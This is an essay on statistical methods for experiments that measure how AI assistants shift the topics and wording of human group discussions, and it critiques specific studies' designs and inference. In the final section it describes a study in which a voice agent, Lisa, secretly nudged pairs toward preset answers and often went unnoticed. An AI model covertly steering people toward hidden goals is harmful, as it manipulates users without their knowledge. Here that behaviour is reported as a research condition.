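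The puzzle experiment has this structure. Unlike Named, the published variable After stays at 1 once the AI has named a curse, so curses from earlier clues serve as comparisons for later ones. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) gives the condition under which a regression of this kind puts negative weight on some effects, meaning that a larger true effect in those rows lowers the estimate. To avoid negative weights, never-treated units must have at least as many rows in total before the first treatment as later-treated units have from the first treatment until their own.

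In a simplified version of the puzzle with an opening segment, five clues and one topic that the AI never names (the symbols), each team provides 1 row of the first kind and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 of the second, so the condition fails badly. Any effect of the first clue that lasts into the final segment would pull the estimate down. This is likely to affect the wording results especially, because their outcome is a running share that keeps changing long after a clue. The estimated rise of 0.06 in the use of the AI's terms may therefore be too low.

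How much this matters in practice is less clear, because the standard regression usually agrees with newer methods on the direction of the effect. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 analyses of staggered policies from 116 economics papers, and compared the standard regression with two newer methods. The first averages clean comparisons, and the second predicts what would have happened without treatment. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with the first method and 12.0% with the second. In only 3.9% and 2.8% did the sign change and the two estimates also differ significantly.

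That is only moderately reassuring for conversations. Hull found significantly fewer reversals with the second method when more units never received the treatment, but a script that names every topic leaves no such units. *Positive Weights Do Not Certify TWFE Inference* (2026) adds that significance tests can be invalid even when no weights are negative.

The simplest fix is to keep two or three topics that the AI never names, and to use only those and the topics it has not yet named as controls. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) similarly drops groups that were already treated at the start. With a regression, the researcher can use Hull's second method, which fits the fixed effects using only rows for topics the AI never named and rows from before it named the others. The fitted model then predicts the count for each remaining row, and the estimate is the average gap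 between actual and predicted counts. This method's standard errors were on average 9% larger than the standard regression's, compared with 40% larger for Hull's first method. It still needs a clean control in every segment, and it doesn't remove displacement.

Dropping a topic for the rest of the session may waste data if the effect fades quickly. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators* suggests counting some periods after a treatment ends as still treated. For example, a researcher could leave the hex out for two segments after its clue, check that talk about it has returned to the level in silent teams, and then use it as a control again.

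Some such limit is hard to avoid when the AI speaks often. Baker and colleagues warn that treatments that turn on and off create too many possible histories to estimate separately. If the AI can raise one of three topics or stay silent at each speaking point, three points already produce 64 histories.

Fresh random draws at each speaking point make the problem easier. Borusyak and Hull (2023), in *Negative Weights are No Concern in Design-Based Specifications*, show that negative weights are not a concern under random assignment, because every unit could equally have ended up treated or untreated. They caution that this may fail with several treatments or many fixed effects. Their result therefore supports a simple comparison of drawn topics with silence better than it supports a model with hundreds of paired effects.

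Random draws can also show how long an effect lasts if the regression includes variables for what the AI named one and two segments earlier. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) finds that independent draws suit estimating the effect at each delay separately, but that letting the treatment persist for several periods at a time is better for estimating a cumulative effect. In a meeting, the assistant would then keep returning to the contract for half an hour.

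### Replies to replies

Most of the talk that follows an AI mention may be a response to other people. Suppose the assistant names the contract and two colleagues comment on it as a result. If each comment prompts 0.6 further comments on average, the two lead to 1.2 more, those lead to 0.72 more, and so on. The total is

2 + 1.2 + 0.72 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.6) = 5.

The *direct effect* is the first two comments and the *total effect* is all five. Difference-in-differences on the full segment estimates the total effect, or as much of it as occurs within the segment. The total effect is the right quantity for judging whether the AI redirects the group, since a discussion of the contract takes up meeting time regardless of who kept it going.

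The direct effect matters when researchers want to apply a result to other groups. In a quieter team, where each comment prompts only 0.3 more, the same two comments lead to a total of 2.9 comments. The assistant's direct effect is the same in that team, but the total is smaller because each comment prompts fewer others.

Controlling for earlier human comments in the regression would distort the estimate of the AI mention's direct effect, because the mention also affects those comments. A team that made three comments because the assistant prompted it would be matched with a team that made three comments even though its assistant never mentioned the contract, probably because it cared more about the contract to begin with. The second team would tend to keep discussing the contract for longer, which would make the assistant look less influential than it was.

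Researchers could get a cleaner measure by checking only whether the first human remark after the AI's mention is about the named topic, and comparing it with the first remark after the same moment in teams where the AI stayed silent. This misses later direct responses to the AI, but no human reply to the mention can have influenced that first remark. Researchers could also send the AI's message privately to one randomly chosen member. Any effect on what the other members say would then have to pass through that person.

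### From raw counts to an estimate

Suppose four product teams each discuss four issues for twenty minutes. At minute 10, an assistant mentions the contract, one of the issues, in teams A and B, which were chosen at random, and stays silent in teams C and D. The table shows mentions in the first and second ten minutes.

| Team | Assistant | Contract | Price | Launch date | Bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
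| A | Names the contract | 3 → 10 | 6 → 4 | 5 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| B | Names the contract | 5 → 10 | 7 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 4 → 2 |
| C | Silent | 4 → 7 | 6 → 4 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 3 |
| D | Silent | 4 → 5 | 5 → 4 | 6 → 5 | 4 → 3 |

The first step is to calculate the changes for each team. In team A, the contract gains 7 mentions. The other three issues together go from 15 mentions to 9, a loss of 2 each.

| Team | Change for the contract | Average change for other issues | Difference |
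|---|---|---|---|
| A | +7 | −2 | 9 |
| B | +5 | −2 | 7 |
| C | +3 | −1 | 4 |
| D | +1 | −1 | 2 |

A before-and-after comparison in teams A and B gives an effect of 6. Using the other issues as controls raises it to 8, the average of 9 and 7. But the silent teams also turned towards the contract, with an average difference of 3. Subtracting this gives a triple difference of 8 − 3 = 5. A regression with all three paired effects gives the same result.

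The triple difference of 5 still includes displacement. Comparing the contract alone across the two sets of teams gives 6 − 2 = 4 extra mentions. The same comparison gives −2 − (−1) = −1 for each of the three other issues, so together they lose three mentions. Three quarters of the extra talk about the contract therefore came from the other issues, and the displacement formula gives 4 × (1 + 0.75/3) = 5, which matches the triple difference.

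Total talk stays at 19 mentions in the teams with the assistant and falls from 19 to 18 in the silent teams, so the assistant adds one mention overall. In the second ten minutes, the contract gets 53% of mentions with the assistant and 33% without it. The estimated effect is four mentions for "more talk" and 19 percentage points for "a larger share". Using only the control topics for comparison, without the silent teams, would have given an estimate of 8 mentions, twice the right answer and further from it than the plain before-and-after estimate.

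## How many groups a study needs and how certain its result is

The four product teams gave a triple difference of five mentions. With only two teams on each side, that could easily be luck, however many remarks each team made. Remarks in the same conversation are related because teammates answer each other, share a vocabulary and get stuck on the same problems. If a study counts each remark as independent evidence, its result will look more certain than it is.

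### A hundred remarks from one team

The *design effect* shows how much this matters for comparisons between groups, such as teams with a helpful assistant against teams with an unhelpful one. If each group supplies *m* observations, and *r* is the correlation between two observations from the same group,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

This is the factor by which the variance of the estimate exceeds the variance that independent observations would give. The paper on the puzzle study doesn't report *r*, but with its 1,995 wording observations from 20 teams, even a correlation of 0.05 gives

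1 + (99.75 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 5.9.

Dividing 1,995 by 5.9 gives the equivalent of roughly 336 independent observations, and the standard error is 2.4 times what a calculation that ignores the correlation would give. Longer sessions would hardly help, because at this correlation 20 teams can never supply more than 20/0.05 = 400 independent observations, however long they talk. Forty teams with sessions of the original length would supply about 670.

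The correlation can be much higher. It was 0.86 for results from the same person in *Insights Generator* (2026), which included an experiment with 12 experts. It is 1 for a score that describes a whole team, such as agreement between teammates. If the puzzle study's test of shared mental models gave every member the team's score, and teams were about equal in size, its reported *F* of 5.5 should have been *F*(3,16) ≈ 1.4, with a *p*-value of about 0.3.

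Treating the group as the unit of analysis is safest, because answers from one group are not independent. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) does this by resampling whole groups with all their answers.

### Comparisons within a team

The formula doesn't apply in the same way when researchers compare a team with itself. A talkative team talks more both before and after a clue, so its talkativeness cancels out of the comparison. If lasting differences in talkativeness between teams were the only reason for the correlation, the design effect for a balanced before-and-after comparison would be 1 − *r*, which is slightly below 1.

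This is why paired designs need fewer units. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared two ways of organising AI agents on the same 43 products, so each product served as its own control. If the true effect was 0.44 standard deviations of the paired differences, the design had an 80% chance of finding a significant result (80% *power*).

Teams also differ in how they respond. Team 18 got stuck on the computer hex clue, while another team might have dismissed it in ten seconds. A hundred remarks from Team 18 therefore give a good estimate of its own response but little information about other teams'. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain that group fixed effects remove all the correlation within a group only if whatever the group shares affects every observation in it equally. They recommend using both fixed effects and clustered standard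 errors.

A simple alternative is to calculate one effect per team and run an ordinary *t*-test on those 20 numbers. This treats the team as the unit of analysis and makes it easy to see whether two or three teams produced the whole result.

### Correlation over time

Remarks close together in time are also more alike than remarks half an hour apart, and ignoring this can produce many false positives. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2002) demonstrated the problem in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, using 21 years of data on women's wages in the 50 US states. They picked half the states and a year at random, and pretended that those states had passed a law. Because the laws were imaginary, only about 5% should have shown a "significant" effect, but up to 45% did when conventional standard errors were used.

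The false positive rate was high because wages change slowly and the imaginary laws stayed in force once passed. When Bertrand and colleagues instead switched the laws on and off at random, the rate fell to 6%.

The puzzle study's wording analysis has the same two features, since After stays at 1 and the running share changes slowly. Clustering by team accounts for this, but clustering by team and segment would not. Making a fresh random draw at each speaking point largely avoids the problem, because what the AI names at minute 20 is then a poor predictor of what it names at minute 25.

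Researchers can also collapse each group's data into one average before the AI mention and one after. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) report that this works well even with few groups, if the test accounts for the small number of groups.

### Why clustered standard errors can be too small

Clustered standard errors estimate uncertainty from the residuals, which are the gaps between each group's data and the fitted model. With few groups, each one strongly influences the fitted model, so the residuals come out smaller than the true errors. In the extreme case of a single treated group, the estimated effect absorbs that group's average error completely. MacKinnon and colleagues say the standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

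They also say there is no safe number of groups. Clustered standard errors can be fairly reliable with 20 similar groups and unreliable with 200 very unequal ones. In the simulations by Bertrand and colleagues, clustering by state gave false positives 6% of the time with 20 states, 8.5% with 10 and 15% with 6.

Riedl and colleagues clustered their standard errors by team but don't mention a correction for having few teams. For their comparison of ten helpful with ten unhelpful assistants, the standard errors are probably only a little too small. The separate estimates for each condition are less reliable, because each is based on only five teams, and MacKinnon and colleagues advise particular caution with six or fewer treated groups. For example, the robotic, unhelpful assistant's difference of −0.16 in word adoption has a standard error of 0.06, and the difference would no longer be significant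 if the true standard error were 0.08.

The overall attention effect is more robust. Its *p*-value is below 0.001, so its standard error would have to be at least 1.5 times as large before the result lost significance. The fixed order of the clues is a better reason to doubt this result than the number of teams.

One improvement is the *cluster jackknife*, which recalculates the estimate with each group left out in turn and bases the standard error on how much the results vary. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Hansen that one version's variance estimate is never too small on average, though it can still be too small in a particular study. In simulations with 40 states, *Which Policy Works, and Where?* (2026) found that the jackknife gave false positives 17% of the time when only one state adopted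 a policy at each date, and less than 6% when ten did. Gafarov and Ura (2026), in *Refined Cluster Robust Inference*, instead adjust the threshold for significance, which made a difference in their simulations with as few as 10 groups.

### The wild cluster bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using this method almost every time. It creates thousands of artificial data sets in which the AI has no effect and checks how often they give a result at least as strong as the real one.

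1. Fit the regression with the AI's effect fixed at zero, and save the fitted values and residuals.
2. Toss a coin for each team. On heads, keep all of that team's residuals. On tails, reverse the sign of every one of them.
3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to get an artificial data set.
4. Run the full regression on it and divide the estimated effect by its clustered standard error.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 9,999 times. The *p*-value is the share of artificial results that are larger in size than the real one.

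Using one coin toss for a whole team preserves how closely its remarks are related. With 20 teams, there are about a million possible combinations of tosses, but with five teams there are only 32. In that case, researchers can replace the coin with a random multiplier with six possible values, which gives 7,776 combinations.

When very few groups received the treatment, the method usually produces too few significant results, whereas ordinary clustered errors produce too many. With one treated group, the method may produce almost none.

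### Randomisation inference

Randomisation inference asks how large an effect the random assignment alone could have produced.

1. Calculate the effect from the real data.
2. Leave the transcripts as they are, but reassign the treatment labels in a way that the original procedure could have done.
3. Calculate the "effect" again with the new labels.
4. Repeat this for every possible assignment, or for several thousand random ones.
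5. The *p*-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that give an effect at least as large as the real one.

In the four product teams, the contract gained 9, 7, 4 and 2 mentions relative to the other issues. There were six possible ways to choose which two teams heard the assistant.

| Teams labelled as hearing the assistant | Their average | Average of the others | Difference |
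|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (the real assignment) | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| A and C | 6.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| A and D | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| B and C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| B and D | 4.5 | 6.5 | −2 |
| C and D | 3 | 8 | −5 |

Two of the six differences are at least 5 in size, so the *p*-value is 2/6, or 0.33, the smallest possible two-sided value with four teams. With three teams on each side, the smallest is 2/20 = 0.10, and with four on each side it is 2/70 = 0.03. In *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, Hagemann (2018) developed a related test that performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups, but it needs a lot of data in each group.

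The method tests the hypothesis that the AI had no effect on any group. Remarks don't have to be independent, but the treatment must have been assigned at random by a procedure the researcher knows. If an assistant named the contract because the supplier had just e-mailed, reshuffling the labels would create assignments that could never have happened.

The puzzle study meets this condition only in part. To test the effect of the clues' quality, a researcher could keep each team's voice and reshuffle the helpful and unhelpful labels among the ten teams with that voice, which gives 252 × 252 = 63,504 possible assignments. But the researcher can't test a clue's effect on its own topic this way, because every team heard the clues in the same order. If a study rotated the order, the researcher would redraw each team's order. If it used fresh random draws at each speaking point, the software would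 redraw every mention with its recorded probability.

In *Which Policy Works, and Where?*, randomisation inference kept false positives between 4.4% and 5.3% throughout. But it can't make up for having few groups. Bertrand and colleagues found that with six states it gave the right false positive rate but detected a real 2% rise in wages only about 7% of the time.

### When a study finds no difference

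Riedl and colleagues write that spillover occurs robustly across "settings, modalities, tasks, and AI qualities". For attention, the evidence is the lack of a significant difference between conditions in the 2024 account. How strongly this supports the claim depends on how small a difference the study could have detected.

| Groups on each side | Gap that a simple comparison detects with 80% power |
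|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.4 |

These are standard deviations between group averages. *Insights Generator* gives a similar figure, 1.8 with six participants per condition. The puzzle study had ten teams on each side of its voice and quality comparisons. ArgumentBot's December experiment had roughly 100 groups per condition.

Suppose a clue adds four mentions on average, and the effect varies between teams with a standard deviation of 2. A gap of 1.3 standard deviations is 2.6 mentions, so helpful clues could add 5.3 mentions and unhelpful ones 2.7. A study of this size would miss that difference one time in five, even though helpful clues would be almost twice as effective. If the gap were half as large, the study would miss it more than 70% of the time.

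A study of twenty teams is much better suited to testing whether clues work on average than whether one kind works better than another. The difference between the averages of two halves of a sample has twice the standard error of the overall average, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many teams.

The wording results show the danger of relying on "not significant". The estimate of −0.08 for unhelpful clues has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.03. Helpful clues raised use of the AI's terms by 0.10, so the data are compatible with unhelpful clues having no effect on wording. Readers cannot calculate such an interval for attention because the estimates are unreported. The experiment provides little evidence that a mention redirects talk regardless of the AI's quality or voice, though this may be true.

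Calculating power after the study doesn't solve this. *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?* (2025), a field study of agents talking with groups, reported 63% power and warned that its null results might reflect low sensitivity. The warning is sensible, but *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* notes that power calculated from the observed effect adds nothing to the *p*-value. A confidence interval is more useful. To claim that quality doesn't matter, researchers should state beforehand what difference would be too small to care about, then show that the interval contains only differences smaller than that. If the threshold is half a standard deviation, they need about 70 teams in each condition.

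### More groups or more mentions per group

Suppose researchers want to measure the average effect of an AI mention by comparing segments within teams. They expect the true effect to vary between teams with a standard deviation of 2 mentions, and the results for separate AI mentions in one team to vary by a further 6. With *G* teams and *n* AI mentions in each,

standard error = √((2² + 6²/*n*) / *G*).

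| Teams | AI mentions per team | Standard error | Effect detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 0.89 | 2.6 mentions |
| 20 | 6 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 3 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0.45 | 1.3 |

Doubling the number of teams helps more than doubling the mentions, and with 20 teams no number of mentions can bring the detectable effect below 1.3. The formula also overstates the benefit of extra mentions, because it leaves out overlap between their effects and the chance that people start ignoring the AI. Extra mentions are nearly free, though, while another 20 teams would cost about $2,070 in participants' pay at the puzzle study's rate of $20 an hour for 90-minute sessions, plus staff time. A reasonable plan is to start with three or four mentions per team and spend the rest of the budget on teams.

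Such formulas give only a first guess. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which had 12 clusters, avoided them because they ignore correlation within teams and the small number of clusters. The researchers instead simulated data with a known effect, adding a random shock shared by each team and a separate deviation for each observation, and ran their planned analysis on the simulated data. The smallest effect it detected 80% of the time was the smallest the study could reliably find. A meeting study could estimate the sizes of the shocks from a few pilot sessions.

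### What to preregister

Riedl and colleagues describe their customer-service experiment as preregistered but don't say this about the puzzle experiment. For a study of AI mentions, the plan should fix the following before anyone sees the results:

- Topics: the full list, the rules for coding references to each one, and which topics the AI will never name.
- Window: when counting starts and stops after each AI mention, and what happens if the next mention comes early.
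- Outcome: one main measure, such as human mentions per minute, and whether it includes remarks about the AI itself.
- Exclusions: what to do about failed recordings, missing members and clues that didn't play. Groups should stay in the analysis once the software has assigned them, wherever possible.
- Model: the control topics, fixed effects, level of clustering and test for few groups, along with any comparisons between kinds of assistant.

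The plan should also state the number of groups and when recruitment will stop. If researchers check the data after every few groups and stop at the first significant result, the false positive rate will be well above 5%, even with the right standard errors.

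## Testing whether the AI matters, or any message would do

Suppose a large randomised study finds that teams mention the contract four more times when the assistant names it than when the assistant stays silent. The assistant caused the extra talk, but a note on the table mentioning the contract might have caused just as much. To learn whether it matters that the message came from an AI, researchers need comparison groups that get the same message another way.

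### Five comparisons

In this example, which uses invented figures, each team gets one of four randomly chosen treatments at minute 20. The message is always "the supplier contract is still unsigned".

| At minute 20 | Average mentions of the contract in the next ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| A printed note gives the message | 7 |
| A human facilitator says it | 9 |
| An AI assistant says it | 9 |

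Suppose the assistant adds four mentions of the topic compared with silence, while a note adds two and a person adds four. A manager deciding whether to switch the assistant on needs the first figure, but these results would not support the idea that AI has a special influence on a group's attention.

| Comparison | What the difference identifies |
|---|---|
| AI against silence | The whole effect of the AI speaking, including the interruption |
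| AI against a printed note | The effect of hearing the words from an assistant instead of reading them |
| AI against a human saying the same words | The effect of the speaker being an AI, including its voice and manner |
| Labelled against unlabelled AI | The effect of telling people that the speaker is an AI |
| Relevant against irrelevant mention | The part of the effect that depends on the mention being useful |

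The comparison with a human is the hardest to run fairly. A live facilitator can catch somebody's eye or sound impatient, and may outrank people in the room. Researchers could remove these differences by playing every group the same recording and introducing the speaker as either an AI or a person, but this tests only the effect of what people believe about the speaker. Every team in the puzzle experiment was told that the assistant was an AI, so the experiment made neither comparison.

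In an unlabelled arm, some people will assume they are hearing from a person and others from an AI, so researchers have to ask them afterwards which they believed. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people in group chats could not tell undisclosed AI teammates from human ones better than chance.

Researchers can test relevance by keeping the assistant's message the same and changing whether it matters to the team, for example by telling half the teams beforehand that the legal department has taken over the contract. This is better than having the assistant name the car park instead of the contract, because teams talk about those topics at different rates anyway.

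Comparing two kinds of message usually takes more groups than comparing a message with silence. In the example, the gap between the AI and the note is half the gap between the AI and silence, so detecting it takes about four times as many teams.

### Silence, a note, a person and an AI

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran an experiment close to this design. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each member knew only some of the 30 facts about the cities. They randomly assigned each group to receive no help, a written reminder at the start to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as a facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants from the same recruitment site, and GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds.

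Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts than groups with no help (*p* < 0.001). The reminder added 1.3 facts (*p* = 0.066) and the human facilitator 0.4 (*p* = 0.31). The 1.6-fact difference between GPT-4o and the reminder remained significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.035). The reminder was a single message that faded from the screen once discussion began, but its estimated effect was almost half that of GPT-4o.

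The gap between GPT-4o and the human facilitators doesn't show that being an AI helps. Both had the same core instructions but wrote their own messages. GPT-4o sent about seven messages of 79 words each, while the humans sent about nine messages of nine words each. GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans. A person reading out GPT-4o's messages might have done just as well. The outcome was the total number of facts mentioned, so it also doesn't show whether people took up a topic the facilitator named.

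*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, November 2026) compared groups with an AI only to groups without one. The 138 groups of three people had to pick the best of three job candidates by combining what each member knew. A language model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives. The model didn't have the candidates' ratings, so it could not reveal the answer. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the model and 32.6% of those without it. The success rate was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

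Córdova and colleagues say they compared the model with silence because most groups have no facilitator, and human facilitators are expensive and hard to arrange. That is a good reason if the question is whether to add the model. But a fixed note telling people to pool what they know before voting costs almost nothing, and this design can't show whether the model would work better than the note.

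Riedl and colleagues ask whether static instructions would produce similar spillover, and answer, "Probably—and that is exactly the point." In their view, AI has the same kind of influence as other forms of communication but differs in scale and opacity. People can review, edit and control an instruction sheet, but generative AI is far more complex and variable, so nobody can check every choice of words it makes.

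This is a sensible reason to worry about AI, but neither experiment tested it. The Puzzle Master was a short set of recordings that anyone could have reviewed and edited as easily as an instruction sheet. The puzzle results are evidence about clues that a team hears while it works. The argument from scale needs different evidence, such as how many groups use the same model and whether anyone checks which topics it raises.

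### The "Puzzle Master" and the value of a hint

The assistant's title, "Puzzle Master", may have made teams take it more seriously. Riedl and colleagues reply that puzzle hunts and escape rooms commonly use this name for a neutral facilitator, though they accept that some participants may have taken it to imply authority. They add that hardly anyone rated the assistant as a team leader.

The assistant could still have had authority despite that rating, because a speaker can have authority without leading the team. Contestants assume that a quizmaster knows the answers, for example, even though they don't think of the quizmaster as their leader. The written instructions described the assistant as the "Puzzle Master's Helper", which suggests a connection with whoever set the puzzle. A member of Team 18 defended a dubious clue by saying that the team had to trust the Puzzle Master, and the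 assistant's title was probably part of the reason.

*Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) argues that an AI hosting a discussion decides when to probe and what counts as on-topic, and that its authority can amplify its errors. The paper includes no measurements, but researchers could test this in the puzzle experiment with little extra effort. They could play the same recordings to all teams, introducing the speaker to half of them as the Puzzle Master and to the rest as a program that has never seen the solution.

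Even without the title, following the clues made sense. Suppose trying a clue takes two minutes and a good clue saves ten. A team should then try any clue with more than a 20% chance of being good, and at the start nobody had reason to think the chance was lower.

Helpful and unhelpful clues looked equally promising when they played, so a team that weighed every clue carefully would have started by discussing both. This weakens Riedl and colleagues' argument that the AI's influence is implicit and not conscious, which rests partly on the finding that unhelpful clues drew attention too. The clue still caused the change of topic, but whether teams followed it deliberately matters for other settings. A team that follows hints for good reasons might ignore an assistant's reminder about something the team doesn't care about.

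The existing transcripts could help separate the explanations. If teams followed clues because they hoped to benefit, teams with the unhelpful assistant should have followed later clues less than early ones, and this drop should have been faster than in teams with the helpful assistant. If hearing a topic named was enough, the two sets of teams should look similar throughout. With ten teams of each kind, only a large difference would show up.

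A new experiment could tell teams that the assistant names curses at random and has no information about them. Any remaining effect would not come from teams hoping for a useful hint. Teams might still be sensible to follow the assistant, because a random suggestion can help them agree on where to start.

### The customer-service experiment

Study 1 in the paper by Riedl and colleagues used an ordinary chatbot without an impressive title, and measured its effect after the AI was gone. The researchers recruited 97 people on campus at a private university on the US East Coast. Participants used ChatGPT-4o to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the chatbot either formal or empathic. For each complaint, the chatbot offered a draft reply and two refinements, and participants wrote an average of about one additional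 prompt.

Each participant then spoke face to face with an interviewer for about five minutes. The interviewers didn't know which chatbot the participant had used, and they asked about the work, not the AI. One question was what approach a customer-service team should agree on for answering complaints.

The researchers tested whether people reused their own chatbot's words:

1. For each participant, they listed the words the chatbot had written, leaving out very common words and reducing the rest to their stems.
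2. They counted how many words in each interview remark were on that participant's list. The average was 3.00.
3. They replaced each participant's list with the list of a randomly chosen person who had used the other chatbot, and counted again.
4. They repeated the replacement 2,000 times. The average count was 2.79.
5. The *p*-value is the share of the 2,000 rounds in which the replacement lists matched at least as many words as the real ones. It was 0.0185, or 37 rounds.

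The replacement lists control for words that anyone would use when discussing complaints. "Please" and "response" were common with both chatbots, so they add about equally to both averages. "Sorry" was on 35 lists from the empathic chatbot and 3 from the formal one, while "regarding" was on 3 from the empathic chatbot and 32 from the formal one.

Because everyone used a chatbot, the test compares one AI style with another. A human trainer or a printed style guide with the same phrases might have had the same effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) shows how to add a human comparison group. Its participants discussed a topic with either a chatbot or a person through the same interface, then discussed it again with a human partner.

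The test also has two weaknesses. First, every replacement list comes from the other chatbot. If the empathic chatbot happened to get more people who say "sorry" anyway, the real lists would match better in nearly every round, even if the chatbots had no influence. Second, the test doesn't reshuffle which participants belonged to which condition, as a full randomisation test would, so the *p*-value is probably too small.

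The other problem is that participants influenced their own lists. Someone who types "refund" in a prompt will probably see "refund" in the reply and may well say it again in the interview. That match reflects the person's vocabulary, not the chatbot's style. The researchers could fix this by replacing each person's list with one from somebody else who used the same chatbot, and comparing that with a list from the other chatbot.

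The effect was small, at 0.21 extra words per remark, or about one extra word in every five remarks. The paper describes it as roughly one extra word in a typical remark of 20 words, based on a regression that estimated a 16% increase (95% confidence interval about 1% to 36%). But 16% of 2.79 is only 0.45 words. A remark would need about six matching words to begin with for a 16% increase to add a whole word.

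The 16% is hard to explain. Each remark enters the regression twice, once with its real list and once with a replacement, and the control variables are the same both times. A Poisson regression on such pairs should give the ratio of the two averages, 3.00/2.79, an increase of 7.5%. The 16% may come from a different set of counts, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

The preregistration also mentioned comparing participants' written answers about which strategies their team should adopt for handling complaints. This comparison found no significant difference between the chatbots (*p* = 0.442). The researchers point out that the answers were short and varied greatly between people, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. But the question was almost the same as the one in the interview, so this result does not support the paper's further claim that the chatbot changed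 how people thought about the work.

The experiment measures wording. It doesn't show that an AI can change the subject, because the interviewer chose the subject. At most, some of the matching words may reflect a change in content, since a person who says "sorry" could be advising the team to apologise.

### Several agents in one group

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* compares AI speakers with human ones more directly. Each session had 24 members, a mix of people and AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and both partners described the same abstract shape in one sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more for higher scores, so copying was reasonable here too.

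| AI agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

The researchers conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinder agreement, and a large majority lead the group to adopt the agents' descriptions. With three agents, the group settled on phrases about a sitting rabbit, but with 18 it talked about triangles and squares.

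Judging by the numbers of participants, each row describes only one group. A group that happens to use "rabbit" in an early round may stick with it, so another group with three agents could have produced a quite different result. The significance tests don't account for these chance differences between groups, and confirming the pattern of rise, fall and rise would take many more groups.

The agents' influence on vocabulary is also smaller than the reported figure suggests. The paper reports that when a third of the members were agents, they contributed 60.7% of the final words. This figure is a score already adjusted for the number of agents, so 50% means that agents and people had equal influence per head. For a single word, a score of 60.7% would mean that agents accounted for about 44% of its early uses.

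The agents all ran on the same model, and even before the first exchange their descriptions were much more alike than people's were. This matters for the argument about scale, because eighteen such agents are a bit like one person with eighteen votes. When the researchers used a weaker model for eight of the 24 members, final similarity was 0.725 instead of 0.534. They attribute this to the weaker model's less consistent wording. If they are right, the effect depends on how the agents write, and knowing that they are AI is not enough to predict it.

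Participants knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones. Afterwards they reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they guessed AI (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.67), after adjusting for features such as similarity and length. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they thought came from an AI, but that group had only six people.

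These ratings don't show that believing a partner is an AI makes people resist its words. Nobody randomised the guesses, so a participant who disliked a stiff description may have guessed AI for that reason. The ratings also record what people said they would do after the game was over. Because everyone described the same shape throughout, this experiment too tests wording, not choice of topic.

### How prominent the agent is on the screen

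Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied conversations in which an agent could change the topic. In video calls, 18 pairs of people who already knew each other advised a fictional school on three questions, for 12 to 15 minutes each. A voice agent called Lisa, based on GPT-4o, had a preferred answer to each question and nudged the discussion towards it. The pairs didn't know this.

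Every pair used three layouts, and the researchers varied which layout went with which question. In Roundtable, the agent appeared at a virtual table with the participants and could speak during pauses. In Peripheral, it appeared outside the circle and could only raise a hand until someone invited it in. In Breakout, it was absent from the shared room, and each participant could consult it privately.

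Participants talked to or about the agent in very different patterns in Breakout than in Roundtable or Peripheral, with differences of 1.8 and 1.7 standard deviations. But their ratings of how much the agent had influenced the final decision, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ significantly between layouts. Eighteen pairs may have been too few to detect a fair-sized difference. People are also poor judges of influence they haven't noticed, and the researchers thought the agent's persuasion often went unnoticed in Breakout.

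One pair had agreed to base a course on cultural experiences, but after talking to the agent in private, they came back focused on trade. One said the agent had suggested linking a Japanese tea ceremony to trade routes. The other liked the idea and proposed looking at how trade related to their own city, which shaped the rest of the discussion. The agent probably redirected a conversation it could not hear, but without a comparison group, we can't rule out that the pair would have turned to trade on their own.

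Politeness led participants to give the agent extra chances to speak when it was at the table. They often invited it to join in when the conversation slowed, and one compared it to a third co-worker. Another admitted to being gentler with it because "[their] partner was watching". An AI can therefore gain time in a discussion because people want to look polite to each other, whatever they think of its advice.

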